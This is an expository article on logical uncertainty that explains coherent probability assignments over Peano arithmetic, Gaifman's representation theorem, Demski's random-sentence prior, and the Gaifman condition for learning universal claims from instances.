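# Assigning probabilities to the sentences of mathematical theories: logical uncertainty and what can be learned

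## What does it mean to give a mathematical sentence a probability?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a sentence whose truth or falsity is already fixed by logic and accepted axioms, but which the reasoner has not worked out. It differs from empirical uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a coin toss, because thinking alone can reduce it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose program the observer knows. She may be unsure of the output because the input was chosen by a coin toss she did not see, in which case thinking does not help. Or she may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and she has not done the calculation. Researchers study what probabilities a reasoner should give to mathematical sentences, how those probabilities should fit together, and whether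 any procedure can calculate them. The problem goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Logicians and philosophers developed it in the 1960s, and researchers interested in artificial intelligence took it up again in the 2010s.

An old mistake about prime numbers shows what such a probability is about. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents n, up to 257, for which he claimed that 2^n − 1 is prime. The list included 67. Mersenne admitted, according to PrimePages' *Mersenne Primes*, that he could not have tested all the numbers. The historian Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, reports a reconstruction on which Mersenne went by a pattern: he kept exponents that differ by 1 from a power of 2 or by 3 from a power of 4, and 67 is 64 + 3. Two centuries later Édouard Lucas announced that his calculations indicated that 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 were both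 composite, that is, products of smaller numbers. The American mathematician Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, then gave the factors of the smaller one:

2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

So Lucas was right about 67 but wrong about 89. Corry notes that R. E. Powers, a railway employee, found in 1911 that 2^89 − 1 is prime.

Only opinions about the number changed, and they were held with different degrees of confidence. Cole wrote of his method that repeated failure to find a certain pattern in a table of remainders leaves "a strong presumption amounting almost to certainty" that a number is composite. A probability for a mathematical sentence expresses the strength of such a presumption as a number.

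### What can stand between a reasoner and the answer

A long but finite computation settles whether 2^67 − 1 is prime, which Mersenne didn't know. It divides the number by every whole number from 2 up to its square root, about twelve billion. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives a more extreme example, the 10^100th digit of π. A program for finding this digit exists, but the resources to run it don't. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, although nothing about the digit is random and nobody has proved that the digits of π are evenly spread.

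With a conjecture, the reasoner doesn't even have a program that is sure to settle the question. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. When Garrabrant and colleagues used it as an opening example in 2016, mathematicians had neither proved nor refuted it, and they knew of no calculation that was sure to do either.

The axioms also leave some sentences undecided, so a search for a proof or refutation of one of them would never end. The usual example for Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers, is the sentence "PA is consistent", meaning that no contradiction follows from PA. Kurt Gödel showed that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove this sentence. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* sets out the argument. Gödel constructed a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "PA does not prove G", and he showed that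 a consistent PA does not prove G. That reasoning can be carried out within PA, so PA proves "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove G". A proof in PA of PA's consistency would therefore give a proof of G, which a consistent PA does not have. The encyclopedia article *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that if the consistency of PA is added as a new axiom, the enlarged system cannot prove its own consistency either.

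### Sentences, theories and models

A first-order sentence of arithmetic is a statement built from 0, the successor function S ("the next number"), addition, multiplication and "less than", using the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" and the quantifiers "for every number" and "there is a number". "First-order" means that the quantifiers range over numbers, not sets of numbers. "For every x there is a prime y greater than x" is such a sentence, once we write out "prime" in terms of multiplication.

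A theory is a set of axioms together with every sentence that follows from them. In PA, the first axioms are that 0 is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors. Addition is governed by the axioms x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), and multiplication by a similar pair. The remaining axioms are for induction. If 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for each property that the language can express, so there are infinitely many, but a program can check whether any given sentence is one of them.

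A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule. The core of a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 is S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)), which uses each addition rule once. Since checking a proof is mechanical, a program can print all the theorems of PA one after another. But it cannot, in general, determine that a given sentence will never appear.

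A model of a theory is a structure in which all the axioms are true. For PA, this is a collection of objects with a zero, a successor function, addition and multiplication. The standard model of PA is the ordinary natural numbers. PA also has nonstandard models, which contain the ordinary numbers and further objects larger than all of them. By another theorem of Gödel's, a sentence is provable in PA exactly when it is true in every model of PA. So if PA is consistent, the sentence "PA is consistent", which PA cannot prove, is false in some model. Arithmetic expresses facts about proofs by giving each proof a code number. In this model, some object satisfies the formula "x is the code of a proof of 0 = 1", but that object is not an ordinary number, so no actual proof corresponds to it.

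A completion of PA is a consistent set of sentences that contains PA and, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. The sentences true in the standard model form one completion, and those true in the odd model just described form another, which contains "PA is inconsistent".

Logicians grade sentences by the pattern of their quantifiers. In what follows a "mechanical check" is a test that a program always finishes.

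- A Π1 sentence says that every number passes a mechanical check. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is Π1. So is the consistency of PA: no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1.
- A Σ1 sentence says that some number passes a mechanical check, for instance that there is an odd perfect number (one equal to the sum of its smaller divisors).
- A Π2 sentence says that for every number there is another such that a mechanical check succeeds. The twin prime conjecture has this form: for every n there is a p above n such that p and p + 2 are both prime.
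- A Σ2 sentence says that there is a number such that, for every other number, a mechanical check succeeds. "There is a largest prime of the form 2^n − 1" is an example.

The grading matters because PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. The proof gives a number that passes the check and carries the check out. So if Goldbach's conjecture is false, PA refutes it with an even number that is not the sum of two primes. It follows that if PA leaves the conjecture undecided, the conjecture is true. The twin prime conjecture has no such guarantee, since a long stretch of numbers without twin primes does not refute it and no finite list of twin primes proves it.

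A quantity is computable if a program, given any degree of precision, prints a value that close to it and stops; π is computable. A quantity is limit-computable if a program's successive guesses approach it, without any indication of how close the current guess is. For example, no program can correctly sort all Π1 sentences into true and false, but a program can guess "true" for each sentence, test 0, 1, 2 and so on, and switch permanently to "false" if some number fails. It eventually settles on the right answer for every sentence, but someone who reads "true" after a trillion steps cannot tell whether the answer will later change to "false". The guess in this example changes at most once. Guesses for other limit-computable quantities can change more often, and Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, stress that in general one does not even know whether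 the current guess is too high or too low.

### Coherent assignments

Suppose a reasoner gives every sentence φ of arithmetic a probability P(φ) between 0 and 1. The assignment is coherent over PA if it satisfies two axioms, here in the form that Mercier and colleagues use:

1. If PA proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

Any other theory can take the place of PA. Two familiar rules follow. PA proves that φ and not-φ are not both true, so axiom 2 gives P(φ or not-φ) = P(φ) + P(not-φ). PA also proves "φ or not-φ", so by axiom 1 the left side is 1. Hence

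P(not-φ) = 1 − P(φ).

Now suppose that PA proves "if φ then ψ". Then φ and not-ψ are not both true, and axiom 2 gives P(φ or not-ψ) = P(φ) + P(not-ψ) = P(φ) + 1 − P(ψ). No probability exceeds 1, so

P(φ) ≤ P(ψ).

A sentence is never more probable than what it provably implies. The rule looks harmless, but it forces logical omniscience, which is certainty of every logical consequence of what one accepts. Let φ be any theorem of PA, however long its shortest proof:

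If PA proves φ, then PA also proves "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ". Therefore 1 = P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(φ), so P(φ) = 1.

Axiom 1 already assigns probability 1 to theorems, so the conclusion is no surprise. The two lines also show that exempting difficult theorems from axiom 1 would not avoid it. If the reasoner is certain of one trivial sum, the implication rule still gives every difficult theorem probability 1.

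PA proves Cole's equation, so every coherent assignment gives "2^67 − 1 is prime" probability 0, and would have done so in 1644, when Mersenne claimed it was prime. A coherent assignment also gives probability 1 to the correct digit at the 10^100th place of π and probability 0 to the other nine. Only sentences that PA neither proves nor disproves can have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. For example, a coherent reasoner may give "PA is consistent" probability 0.9 and its negation 0.1. Yuan describes the remaining uncertainty as uncertainty about which model of PA is the "true" natural numbers.

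If a coherent assignment gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 0.6, it follows that PA neither proves nor refutes the conjecture. A coherent probability of 0.6 for Goldbach's conjecture would entail that the conjecture is true, because PA would refute it if it were false, and its probability would then be 0. A mathematician who calls a conjecture "60 per cent" likely does not mean to imply either of these things. Mercier and colleagues add that logical omniscience about arithmetic is impossible for a program as well as unrealistic, because no program can compute a coherent assignment.

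### The betting argument

The traditional defence of coherence comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who treated probabilities as prices. Let P(φ) be the price in dollars at which the reasoner will either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true. Suppose that φ implies ψ, but the reasoner prices φ at 70 cents and ψ at 60. A bookie sells her the φ ticket, buys the ψ ticket from her, and gains 10 cents. If φ is true, so is ψ, and the two payments cancel. If only ψ is true, she owes the bookie another dollar. If neither is true, neither ticket pays. She therefore loses at least 10 cents in every case. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and a reasoner whose prices are coherent is safe from it.

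The problem with this argument is the phrase "whatever happens". In ordinary betting, it covers outcomes that neither party can foresee, and the bookie wins without knowing more about the world than his customer. In mathematics, he may win because he knows more. Suppose that in the summer of 1903 someone priced "2^67 − 1 is prime" at 5 cents, and her bookie was Cole, who already had the factors in his notebook. Cole could sell her as many tickets as she would take and could not lose. Her price was not foolish, because she would have needed a long calculation to be sure it was too high, either a search for factors or a method of Lucas's that tests whether a number is prime without finding its factors. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the general objection that the bookie needs only one logical fact the reasoner does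 not have. The argument therefore shows that a reasoner who has seen that φ implies ψ should not price φ above ψ, but it gives her no reason to respect implications whose proofs she has no means of finding. Ian Hacking, and later Eells, asked for a weaker requirement.

### What a reasoner can learn from

A reasoner learns a true sentence if the probability it assigns to the sentence tends to 1 as evidence accumulates. This definition has little content until one specifies what counts as evidence, and writers on the subject have meant at least three different things by the term.

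Evidence for a mathematical sentence can come from checking instances of it. The philosopher David Corfield, in a comment under Yuan's essay, imagines someone who is 50 per cent sure of a formula she has worked out for the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off. A friend tells her that when the height is 0, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula would have to pass this test. If there was a 10 per cent chance that the formula was wrong and would pass anyway, Bayes' theorem raises her confidence to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent. A coherent reasoner could not make this update. Her probability for φ given evidence e is P(φ and e) / P(e), and if e is a theorem, then P(e) = 1 and the result is just P(φ). Since PA proves every true instance of Goldbach's conjecture, checking even numbers cannot change her probability for the conjecture. Instances can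 change a coherent reasoner's probabilities only if her axioms don't settle them, as they don't settle the colour of the next swan.

The evidence may instead be proofs that appear over time. Garrabrant and colleagues model this with a slow process that outputs theorems one at a time, while the reasoner tries to assign good probabilities to sentences the process has not yet reached. Their example is Yitang Zhang's theorem on the gaps between primes (2014), which left the twin prime conjecture unproved but tempted them to believe it more firmly. Corfield quotes the topologist John Morgan on a similar case. Experts had no settled view of the Poincaré conjecture until William Thurston worked on a broader conjecture. His work had no direct bearing on Poincaré's, but afterwards most experts believed both.

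A reasoner may also revise a probability without any outside information, just because she has had more time to compute. As Yuan notes, the prime number theorem makes 1/ln N a reasonable first guess for the probability that a large number N is prime. For a number the size of 2^67 − 1, this is about 2 per cent, and noticing that the number is odd doubles it. Cole searched for factors up to sixteen million and found none. Taken by itself, that result should have raised the probability to roughly 60 per cent, although the number is in fact composite. More computing time has a different effect with a limit-computable assignment, where the program's estimates keep changing but the probabilities themselves stay fixed.

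The consistency of PA shows how much these kinds of evidence can differ. If PA's theorems are all true of the natural numbers, then every instance of the consistency statement, "n is not the code of a proof in PA of 0 = 1", passes when checked. A reasoner who generalises from instances may well become nearly certain that PA is consistent. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so a reasoner who waits for a proof in PA will never get one, however much computing power she has.

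## How is a probability for every sentence constructed?

The simplest coherent assignment comes from a single completion of PA. It gives probability 1 to every sentence in the completion and 0 to every other sentence. This satisfies both axioms of coherence, but a reasoner with this assignment has no uncertainty. We can get values in between by weighting two completions, for example 0.9 for one that contains "PA is consistent" and 0.1 for one that contains its negation. The probability of a sentence is then the total weight of the completions that contain it, so "PA is consistent" has probability 0.9. The assignment is still coherent. Every coherent assignment can be built this way if the weight may be spread over infinitely many completions.

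### The representation theorem

Write [φ] for the set of completions of PA that contain φ. The representation theorem has two halves:

- Every probability measure m on the completions of PA yields a coherent assignment, by the rule P(φ) = m([φ]).
- Every coherent assignment P comes from exactly one such measure.

A probability measure assigns each measurable set a size between 0 and 1, with 1 for the whole space. It is countably additive, meaning that the size of a union of countably many non-overlapping sets is the sum of their sizes. Yuan states the theorem for models instead of completions, but this doesn't affect the probabilities, because models that make the same sentences true correspond to the same completion. Yuan believes the theorem is due to Haim Gaifman, whose *Concerning measures in first order calculi* appeared in 1964.

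Scott and Krauss (1966), in *Assigning Probabilities to Logical Formulas*, start from ordinary probability theory, where textbooks begin with a space of possible outcomes and a measure on it. They remark that in practice people hardly mention the space. People talk about the probability that a quantity X is at least 0 without mentioning the set of outcomes where this happens. Assigning probabilities to sentences leaves out the space from the beginning, and the theorem recovers it.

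The first half of the theorem is easy to prove. If PA proves φ, then [φ] is the whole space and has size 1. If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then [φ] and [ψ] do not overlap, so the size of their union, [φ or ψ], is the sum of their sizes.

The second half starts from P and defines the size of [φ] as P(φ). This definition is unambiguous because two sentences that belong to the same completions are provably equivalent in PA and so have the same probability. Sizes also add for finitely many non-overlapping sets. The difficulty is that this does not, in general, guarantee countable additivity. In a lottery over all the natural numbers where every number has the same chance, each number must have probability 0, although some number is sure to win. A finitely additive rule can allow this, but a countably additive measure can't, since infinitely many zeros add up to 0.

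This kind of failure cannot occur for completions because of the compactness theorem, which says that a set of sentences is consistent if every finite part of it is. The theorem holds because a proof of a contradiction has finitely many lines and so uses finitely many of the sentences. Take sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, each implying the one before, and suppose that no completion of PA contains all of them. Then PA together with the whole list is inconsistent. By compactness, finitely many of the φ's already contradict PA, and the strongest of these, φₙ, contradicts it alone, so P(φₙ) = 0. Thus, for such a sequence, if the sets [φ₁], [φ₂], … have no completion in common, their sizes fall to 0. For a finitely additive rule, this is equivalent to countable additivity. Carathéodory's extension theorem, a standard result of measure theory, then extends the sizes in exactly one way to every set that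 countable operations can build from the sets [φ].

To describe the lottery, we can add a name c to the language for the winning number, with no axioms about which number it is. A coherent reasoner may give each of the sentences "c = 0", "c = 1", "c = 2" and so on probability 0. All the probability then goes to completions that contain the negations of all these sentences. Such completions exist by compactness, and in their models c names an object larger than every ordinary number. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) proves the theorem for a logic whose quantifiers can also range over functions. It also notes that compactness fails if one admits only models in which every exception to a general statement has a name, and that countable additivity then requires the Gaifman condition.

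When a reasoner accepts a new axiom, she removes the completions that contradict it and rescales the rest so that their weights again add up to 1. In an example of Yuan's, a reasoner who comes to believe that PA is consistent removes the completions that contain "PA is inconsistent". The measure also gives a probability to the set of all truths about the ordinary numbers, which no single sentence of arithmetic can express.

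### A weighted mixture of models

Hutter and colleagues build one assignment by listing all the consistent sentences, choosing a model for each, and giving each model a weight. For PA, let χ₁, χ₂, χ₃, … be the sentences consistent with PA, choose a model Mᵢ of PA in which χᵢ is true, and give Mᵢ the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, … add up to 1 because 1/(i(i + 1)) = 1/i − 1/(i + 1), so everything in the sum after the initial 1 cancels. The probability of φ is the total weight of the models in which φ is true.

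The sentence χᵢ is true in Mᵢ, so its probability is at least 1/(i(i + 1)). The assignment therefore gives a positive probability to every sentence consistent with PA, which makes it non-dogmatic over those sentences. The term comes from *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982). The property matters because, under Bayes' theorem, no evidence can raise a probability of 0.

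The construction requires infinitely many free choices, some with large effects. M₁ carries half the total weight, so every sentence true in M₁ has a probability of at least 1/2, even if it is unrelated to χ₁. For example, if χ₁ is "0 = 0" and M₁ is a model in which PA is inconsistent, the reasoner assigns "PA is inconsistent" a probability of at least 1/2.

### Tossing a coin for each open question

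Completing PA at random avoids having to choose models. The process goes through a list of all the sentences of arithmetic in order. If PA and the sentences accepted so far prove the next sentence, it is accepted. If they refute it, its negation is accepted. Otherwise, a fair coin toss decides between the two. No finite stage contains a contradiction, so by compactness the whole collection is consistent, and it is a completion of PA. Let P(φ) be the probability that the process accepts φ. By the representation theorem, P is coherent.

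If the nth sentence on the list is consistent with PA, its probability is at least 2⁻ⁿ, because some consistent run of decisions accepts it after at most n tosses. This assignment is therefore also non-dogmatic over the sentences consistent with PA. But no single completion has positive probability. By Gödel's theorem, PA with finitely many consistent additions always leaves some further sentence undecided, so reaching any particular completion would require infinitely many tosses to land a particular way.

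Hutter and colleagues describe the process as a tree in which each branch divides its probability between "accept φₙ" and "accept not-φₙ" and gives none to a contradictory branch. They show that every coherent assignment corresponds to some way of dividing the probability, so using fair coins is one choice among many. No program can follow this procedure exactly, because it cannot always determine that a question is open, but a program can compute estimates that converge to the resulting probabilities.

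The order of the list affects the result even for two sentences. Let B be "PA is consistent", and let A be "PA with B added as an axiom is consistent". A implies B. If PA's theorems are all true of the ordinary numbers, PA settles neither sentence. If no earlier decision on the list affects them either, three combinations remain open: both are true, only B is true, or neither is.

| | A and B | B but not A | Neither | P(A) | P(B) |
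|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decided first | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| B decided first | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A implies B, so if A comes first, heads makes both sentences true, and tails leaves B to a second toss. If B comes first, tails makes both false, and heads leaves A to a second toss. The same reasoner therefore gives B, the consistency of PA, a probability of 3/4 or 1/2 depending on which sentence she happened to write down first.

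### Demski's prior

In 2012 Abram Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability*, proposed letting chance choose the order as well. His process draws sentences from a random grammar, which writes them symbol by symbol. Every choice of symbol lowers the probability, so short sentences tend to come up more often. To write the number of a variable, for example, the grammar gives each of the ten digits a chance of 1/11 and stopping a chance of 1/11. Variable 7 then gets its number with probability 1/121, and variable 77 with probability 1/1,331. For an assignment over PA, the process runs as follows:

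1. Start with the axioms of PA.
2. Draw a sentence at random.
3. Discard it if it contradicts what is already there, and otherwise keep it.
4. Return to step 2, without end.

The prior probability of φ is the chance that the process eventually keeps φ.

This is coherent because, with probability 1, the process ends in the limit with a completion of PA. When the process draws φ, it keeps φ unless the sentences already there refute it. If they do, they imply not-φ, so nothing the process keeps later can contradict not-φ, and the process will keep not-φ when it next draws it. With probability 1, every sentence comes up again and again, so the process eventually keeps either φ or not-φ. Demski verifies the rules of coherence directly, without the representation theorem. In workshop notes that restate Demski's proposal, Jeremy Hahn makes the chance of drawing a sentence proportional to 2^(−length)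 and also skips sentences that already follow from the earlier ones. Skipping them doesn't change the probabilities, since they add nothing.

The chance q(φ) of drawing φ on a given draw differs from the probability of φ. A short contradiction can easily have a higher q than a long theorem. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains that a distribution over sentences, treated only as objects, could put all its weight on a contradiction, so the probabilities should come from a measure over models. In Demski's process, the rejection step keeps contradictions from being accepted.

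But q does provide a lower bound. Let φ be any sentence consistent with PA. With probability q(φ), the first draw produces φ. At that point only the axioms of PA could contradict it, and they don't, so the process keeps it. Therefore

P(φ) ≥ q(φ).

If PA leaves φ open, the same argument applies to not-φ, and

q(φ) ≤ P(φ) ≤ 1 − q(not-φ).

So Demski's prior, too, is non-dogmatic over the sentences consistent with PA.

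In the case of A and B, the prior averages the two rows of the table. Suppose for simplicity that the process draws only A, B and their negations, and that it draws each sentence as often as its negation. Let w be the chance that the first draw is A or not-A. Then

P(A) = w · 1/2 + (1 − w) · 1/4 = (1 + w)/4,

P(B) = w · 3/4 + (1 − w) · 1/2 = (2 + w)/4.

With w = 1/2, the values are 3/8 and 5/8. Since A mentions B and takes longer to write, w would likely be smaller than 1/2. The full process also draws compound sentences such as "B and not A", which change these values.

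### Filling in the rest from a few given probabilities

Hutter and colleagues first ask whether a reasoner's probabilities for a few sentences can be extended to a coherent assignment over all sentences. With n given sentences there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. An extension exists exactly when each combination can be assigned a non-negative number such that inconsistent combinations get 0, all the numbers add up to 1, and the numbers for the combinations in which a given sentence is true add up to that sentence's probability. If A implies B, there is no solution for P(A) = 0.7 and P(B) = 0.6, while the only solution for P(A) = 0.5 and P(B) = 0.9 assigns 0.5 to both being true, 0.4 to only B being true and 0.1 to neither being true.

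Many assignments usually fit, because the given probabilities say nothing about most other sentences. Hutter and colleagues choose the one closest to a prior assignment R, which could be any of those above. They measure closeness by relative entropy. For the first k sentences on a list, one takes each consistent combination ψ and adds up

P(ψ) · log(P(ψ)/R(ψ)).

The sum never decreases as k grows, and its limit, which may be infinite, is the entropy of P relative to R. It is 0 when P and R agree everywhere, and it is large when P puts much of its weight where R put little. If the given probabilities can be extended at all, and R gives every consistent combination a positive probability, exactly one assignment minimises this quantity. It is

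P(φ) = the sum of P(ψ) · R(φ given ψ),

taken over the consistent combinations ψ of the given sentences. The new opinions change the weights of the combinations, while within each combination the prior's conditional probabilities stay as they were. When all the given probabilities are 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning on the given sentences.

Suppose the reasoner has specified only that P(B) = 0.9. If her prior decides A first, A has 2/3 of B's probability, so P(A) becomes 0.6. If it decides B first, A has half of B's probability, so P(A) becomes 0.45. If she also specifies P(A), the two priors give the same probabilities for A and B, but they can still differ on any sentence whose probability she has not specified.

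### How much does the choice of order or language matter?

The obvious objection to these constructions is that their probabilities depend on arbitrary details, such as the order in which sentences are listed. Nothing about arithmetic makes 3/4 a better probability than 1/2 for the consistency of PA. Demski's prior uses a sentence's length instead of its position on a list, but length depends on the language. Take three unrelated sentences C, D and E, and let Q be "exactly one of C, D and E is true". If the language has short expressions for C and Q, and long ones for D and E, the process will tend to settle C and Q first. If it settles the sentences in that order with fair coins, C has probability 1/2 given Q, while D and E have 1/4 each. A reasoner who learns Q therefore considers C twice as likely as D, although Q is symmetric in the three sentences.

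A defender can answer that coherence never singles out one assignment, and that a reasonable prior only needs to let evidence correct it. Demski's lower bound limits how much evidence this takes. If q(φ) is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, then evidence that is 2²⁰ times as likely if φ is true as if it is false will bring φ to at least even odds. Using a language with a longer expression for φ only means that stronger evidence is needed. Demski conjectures more generally that, in predicting sequences of bits, his prior never needs more than a constant multiple of the evidence needed by a comparable prior built from random computer programs, but he only sketches an argument. A later variant of his prior draws the whole outputs of random programs instead of single sentences. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* sketches an argument, with an acknowledged gap, that on empirical questions even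 this variant lacks the good behaviour of Solomonoff induction, the standard program-based method of prediction.

This answer works better for ravens than for the consistency of PA, because PA already settles every instance of B. Only learning another sentence that PA leaves open could change a coherent reasoner's probability for B, and her prior determines how strongly that sentence bears on B.

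Another response is to choose the probabilities by a principle that doesn't involve an order. *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* imagines an adversary who picks a model after seeing the reasoner's probabilities, and recommends the assignment whose worst possible score is best. The Bayes score is a logarithmic score that rewards high probabilities for what turns out true. The post nevertheless rates Demski's prior as better. The principle also leaves the probabilities dependent on the language, because someone still has to decide which sentences count towards the score and how much, as A and B again show. If only the truth values of A and B count, with equal weight, the best choice is 1/2 for each, which leaves probability 0 for "B but not A". If the three combinations count instead, each gets 1/3, so P(A) = 1/3 and P(B) = 2/3.

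Some orders have worse consequences than an arbitrary 3/4. Hutter and colleagues consider a reasoner who tosses a coin to decide "raven 1 is black", "raven 2 is black" and so on, and turns to general statements only after settling every raven. The probability that the first m ravens are all black is 2⁻ᵐ. "All ravens are black" implies this for every m, so its probability must be 0. The reasoner is certain from the start that some raven is not black, and no number of black ravens will change her mind. If she instead puts "all ravens are black" nth on a single list that also contains the statements about individual ravens, its probability is at least 2⁻ⁿ.

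## When do instances confirm a universal statement?

A reasoner who puts "all ravens are black" on the same list as the statements about individual ravens starts with a positive probability for it. Seeing black ravens may still never convince her that it is true, because that also depends on how probable she thinks it is that there is a non-black raven she has no name for.

### The Gaifman condition

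Suppose the language has names t₁, t₂, t₃, … for objects. Let U be "all x have F", and let Cₙ be "t₁, …, tₙ all have F". U implies every Cₙ, and each Cₙ₊₁ implies Cₙ, so in any coherent assignment

P(C₁) ≥ P(C₂) ≥ P(C₃) ≥ … ≥ P(U).

The numbers P(Cₙ) therefore fall towards a limit that is at least P(U). The Gaifman condition requires the limit to equal P(U), for every property F that the language can express:

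P(all x have F) = the limit of P(t₁, …, tₙ all have F) as n grows.

Gaifman introduced the condition in 1964, and Scott and Krauss named it after him. Equivalently, the probability that something has F is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n named objects has F. In arithmetic, the numerals 0, 1, 2 and so on are enough names, because a term like 3 + 5 names a number that already has a numeral, 8.

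Now suppose that the condition holds and P(U) is positive. "U and Cₙ" says no more than U, so

P(U given Cₙ) = P(U and Cₙ) / P(Cₙ) = P(U) / P(Cₙ).

The denominator tends to P(U), so the ratio tends to 1, and the reasoner learns U from its instances. Conversely, if the ratio tends to 1, then P(U) is positive and P(Cₙ) tends to P(U). Hutter and colleagues therefore state that instances bring a universal claim's probability to 1 if and only if its initial probability is positive and the limit condition holds for it.

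### Exceptions without names

If the limit of P(Cₙ) is higher than P(U), the difference is the weight of the models in which every named object has F but some unnamed object lacks it. Suppose a reasoner gives 0.1 to U, 0.1 to models of that kind, and the remaining 0.8 to models in which some named object lacks F. Then P(Cₙ) = 0.2 + rₙ, where rₙ is the part of the 0.8 that the first n instances have not yet ruled out. Hence

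P(U given Cₙ) = 0.1 / (0.2 + rₙ).

As n grows, rₙ shrinks to 0 and the probability of U rises towards 1/2 but can never pass it. The reasoner still predicts well, because her probability that the next named object has F tends to 1, but she never gets any evidence about the exception she cannot name.

Hutter and colleagues give an example in a language that has 0 and successor but no addition or multiplication. Their model contains 0, 1, 2, … and a second row of numbers that is endless in both directions. A new predicate B is true of every number except one in the second row. Each numeral names a number in the first row, so B(0), B(1), B(2), … are all true, while "all x have B" is false. Induction for B does not exclude this model, because it applies only if B always passes from a number to its successor, and here the number just before the exception has B but the exception does not.

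Whether the exception in this model is unnamed depends on the language. If the language can form the expression "the number that lacks B", that expression names the exception. An assignment could then satisfy the Gaifman condition and still assign probability to the model, and checking B(0), B(1), B(2), … would no longer be enough to learn that all numbers have B. Hutter and colleagues therefore leave such expressions out of their logic.

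### Laplace's rule and Carnap's systems

Even without unnamed exceptions, a sensible-looking rule for predicting ravens can start the universal claim at zero. Laplace's rule of succession is the classic case. If k of the first n ravens were black, it gives the next raven a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being black. The probability that the first n ravens are all black is then

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1),

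because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. "All ravens are black" implies this for every n, so its probability is at most 1/(n + 1) for every n, and must be 0. The rule amounts to treating each raven as a toss of a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. An endless run of black ravens has a positive probability only if the bias is exactly 1, and that single point of a continuous range has probability 0.

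The reasoner can therefore be nearly sure that the next raven will be black while giving no credence to the claim that all ravens are black. After 999 black ravens, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1,000/1,001 that the next one will be black, but only 1/2 that the next thousand all will be.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met the same difficulty. Gaifman and Snir credit him with the first programme for defining probabilities on the sentences of a formal language. As they describe it, his language had names for individuals and finitely many one-place predicates but no quantifiers, and his probabilities were symmetric, meaning that exchanging the names of two individuals changed nothing. His best-known family of rules gives the next raven the probability

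(k + λ/2) / (n + λ)

of being black, where a larger λ makes the reasoner slower to move away from 1/2. Laplace's rule is the case λ = 2. After n black ravens, the probability that the next is black falls short of 1 by (λ/2)/(n + λ). For any positive λ these shortfalls add up to infinity, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, and this drives the probability of an unbroken run to 0. So every rule in the family with a positive λ gives the universal claim probability zero.

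Carnap accepted the result. He argued that an engineer who relies on a law needs only the next few instances to obey it. This reply is fair when the future cases are few compared with the past ones, but weaker for someone who has seen 999 ravens and has to bet on the next thousand.

Symmetry is not what causes the zero, because there is a symmetric assignment without it. Give weight 0.1 to "all ravens are black" and spread the other 0.9 by Laplace's rule. Then P(Cₙ) = 0.1 + 0.9/(n + 1). This tends to 0.1, which is the probability of the universal claim, so the limit condition holds for it. After n black ravens, its probability is

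0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 10).

| Black ravens seen | "All ravens are black" | Next raven is black | Next raven is black, by Laplace's rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 89 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| 899 | 0.99 | 0.99999 | 0.999 |

The odds on the universal claim start at 1 to 9, and n black ravens multiply them by n + 1. A reasoner who started the claim at one in a million would need almost a million black ravens to reach even odds. The speed of confirmation also depends on the alternative hypothesis. If the 0.9 had gone to independent tosses of a fair coin, four black ravens would have raised the claim's probability to 0.64, because a run of black ravens is much less likely under a fair coin than under Laplace's rule.

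### An assignment that covers many claims at once

The 0.1 in this example gives one universal claim a positive probability. Hutter and colleagues prove that a single assignment can do this for a whole class of universal claims. If the language has countably many symbols, there is a coherent assignment that satisfies the Gaifman condition and is non-dogmatic over the sentences that have a separating model. In a separating model, any two different functions that the language can define differ at some argument that has a name. A property is a function whose values are "true" and "false", so if anything in a separating model lacks a definable property, something with a name lacks it.

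The construction is again the weighted mixture of models, but it lists only the sentences that have a separating model and chooses one such model for each. Every listed sentence still starts with a probability above zero, and models with only unnamed exceptions get no weight, so the Gaifman condition holds. Hutter and colleagues also prove a converse, that an assignment must satisfy both requirements to learn from instances every universal claim that has a separating model.

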